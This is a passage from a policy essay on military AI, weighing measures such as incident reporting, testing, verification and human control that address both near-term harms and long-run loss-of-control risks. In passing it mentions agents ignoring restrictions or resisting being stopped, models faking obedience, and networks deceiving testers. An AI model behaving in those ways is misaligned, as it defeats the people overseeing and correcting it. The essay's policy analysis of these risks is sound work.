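### Measures that serve both purposes

The White House claimed in 2016 that the right policies were nearly the same whether or not people feared superintelligence. Some of the responses it received support this. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that most researchers doubted the prospects for superintelligence. He still thought safety research was urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering that would draw on other branches of engineering. Ten years later, the claim holds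 for a fair number of policies.

Incident reporting is probably the best of them. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets American pilots report their own mistakes in confidence, with some protection from punishment, and investigators have learned from many errors that never caused a crash. A similar system for military AI could collect false intelligence reports, like the one about the Chinese ship, and cases in which an agent ignored a restriction, which METR wants companies to record. Much of this would have to stay classified, but it would still be useful if the right people read it.

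Testing also helps with both current and long-run risks, up to a point. An organisation that learns to build secure test environments and hire independent evaluators can use them to check whether a chatbot misreads cargo manifests and whether an agent resists being stopped. But measuring how accurately a model reads manifests doesn't show whether it will obey an order to stop.

Verification is much less developed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for showing a rival what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, think researchers' attention to superintelligence may lead them to neglect immediate military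 dangers. But their list of military risks includes the gradual loss of human influence and models that fake obedience, so the research they want would help with both concerns.

They also say that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without accepting limits. These measures can be set up quickly and reversed easily, so they fit Collingridge's advice and remain useful under almost any forecast.

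Human authority over weapons can help with long-run risks if it includes the power to stop a system as well as to approve its actions. The International Committee of the Red Cross has begun to connect the two, using a long-run worry to strengthen the argument for a near-term rule. ABC Color reports that, after the November conference, the committee argued that states had no time to lose in regulating autonomous weapons because AI systems had shown in 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

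### Where priorities conflict

The policies differ most on speed. An officer who wants fewer misidentified targets may reasonably ask for a more capable model, while someone worried about loss of control may want that model delayed. Narayanan and Kapoor identify a similar conflict over access. Restricting powerful models to a few users might prevent dangerous uses, but it would also deprive many defenders of the tools they need to protect hospitals and power grids.

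Rules on human control can also divide the two camps. Requiring a person to supervise every drone until impact would prevent some strikes on civilian cars, but it would make the drones useless when jammed. The requirement would do little about loss of control, since a drone that flies for twenty minutes cannot copy itself. The military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar describe are the greater long-run worry, but a convention on conventional weapons may never cover them, and diplomats who spend the next two years on drones will have less time to work on these agents.

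Staff and money are also limited, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions rather than budgets. Few people can both read a classified targeting system and understand how a neural network might deceive its testers, and each of them can work on only one project at a time. A defence ministry with ten such people must decide how many should examine the software its officers already use and how many should prepare for agents it expects to buy in three years.
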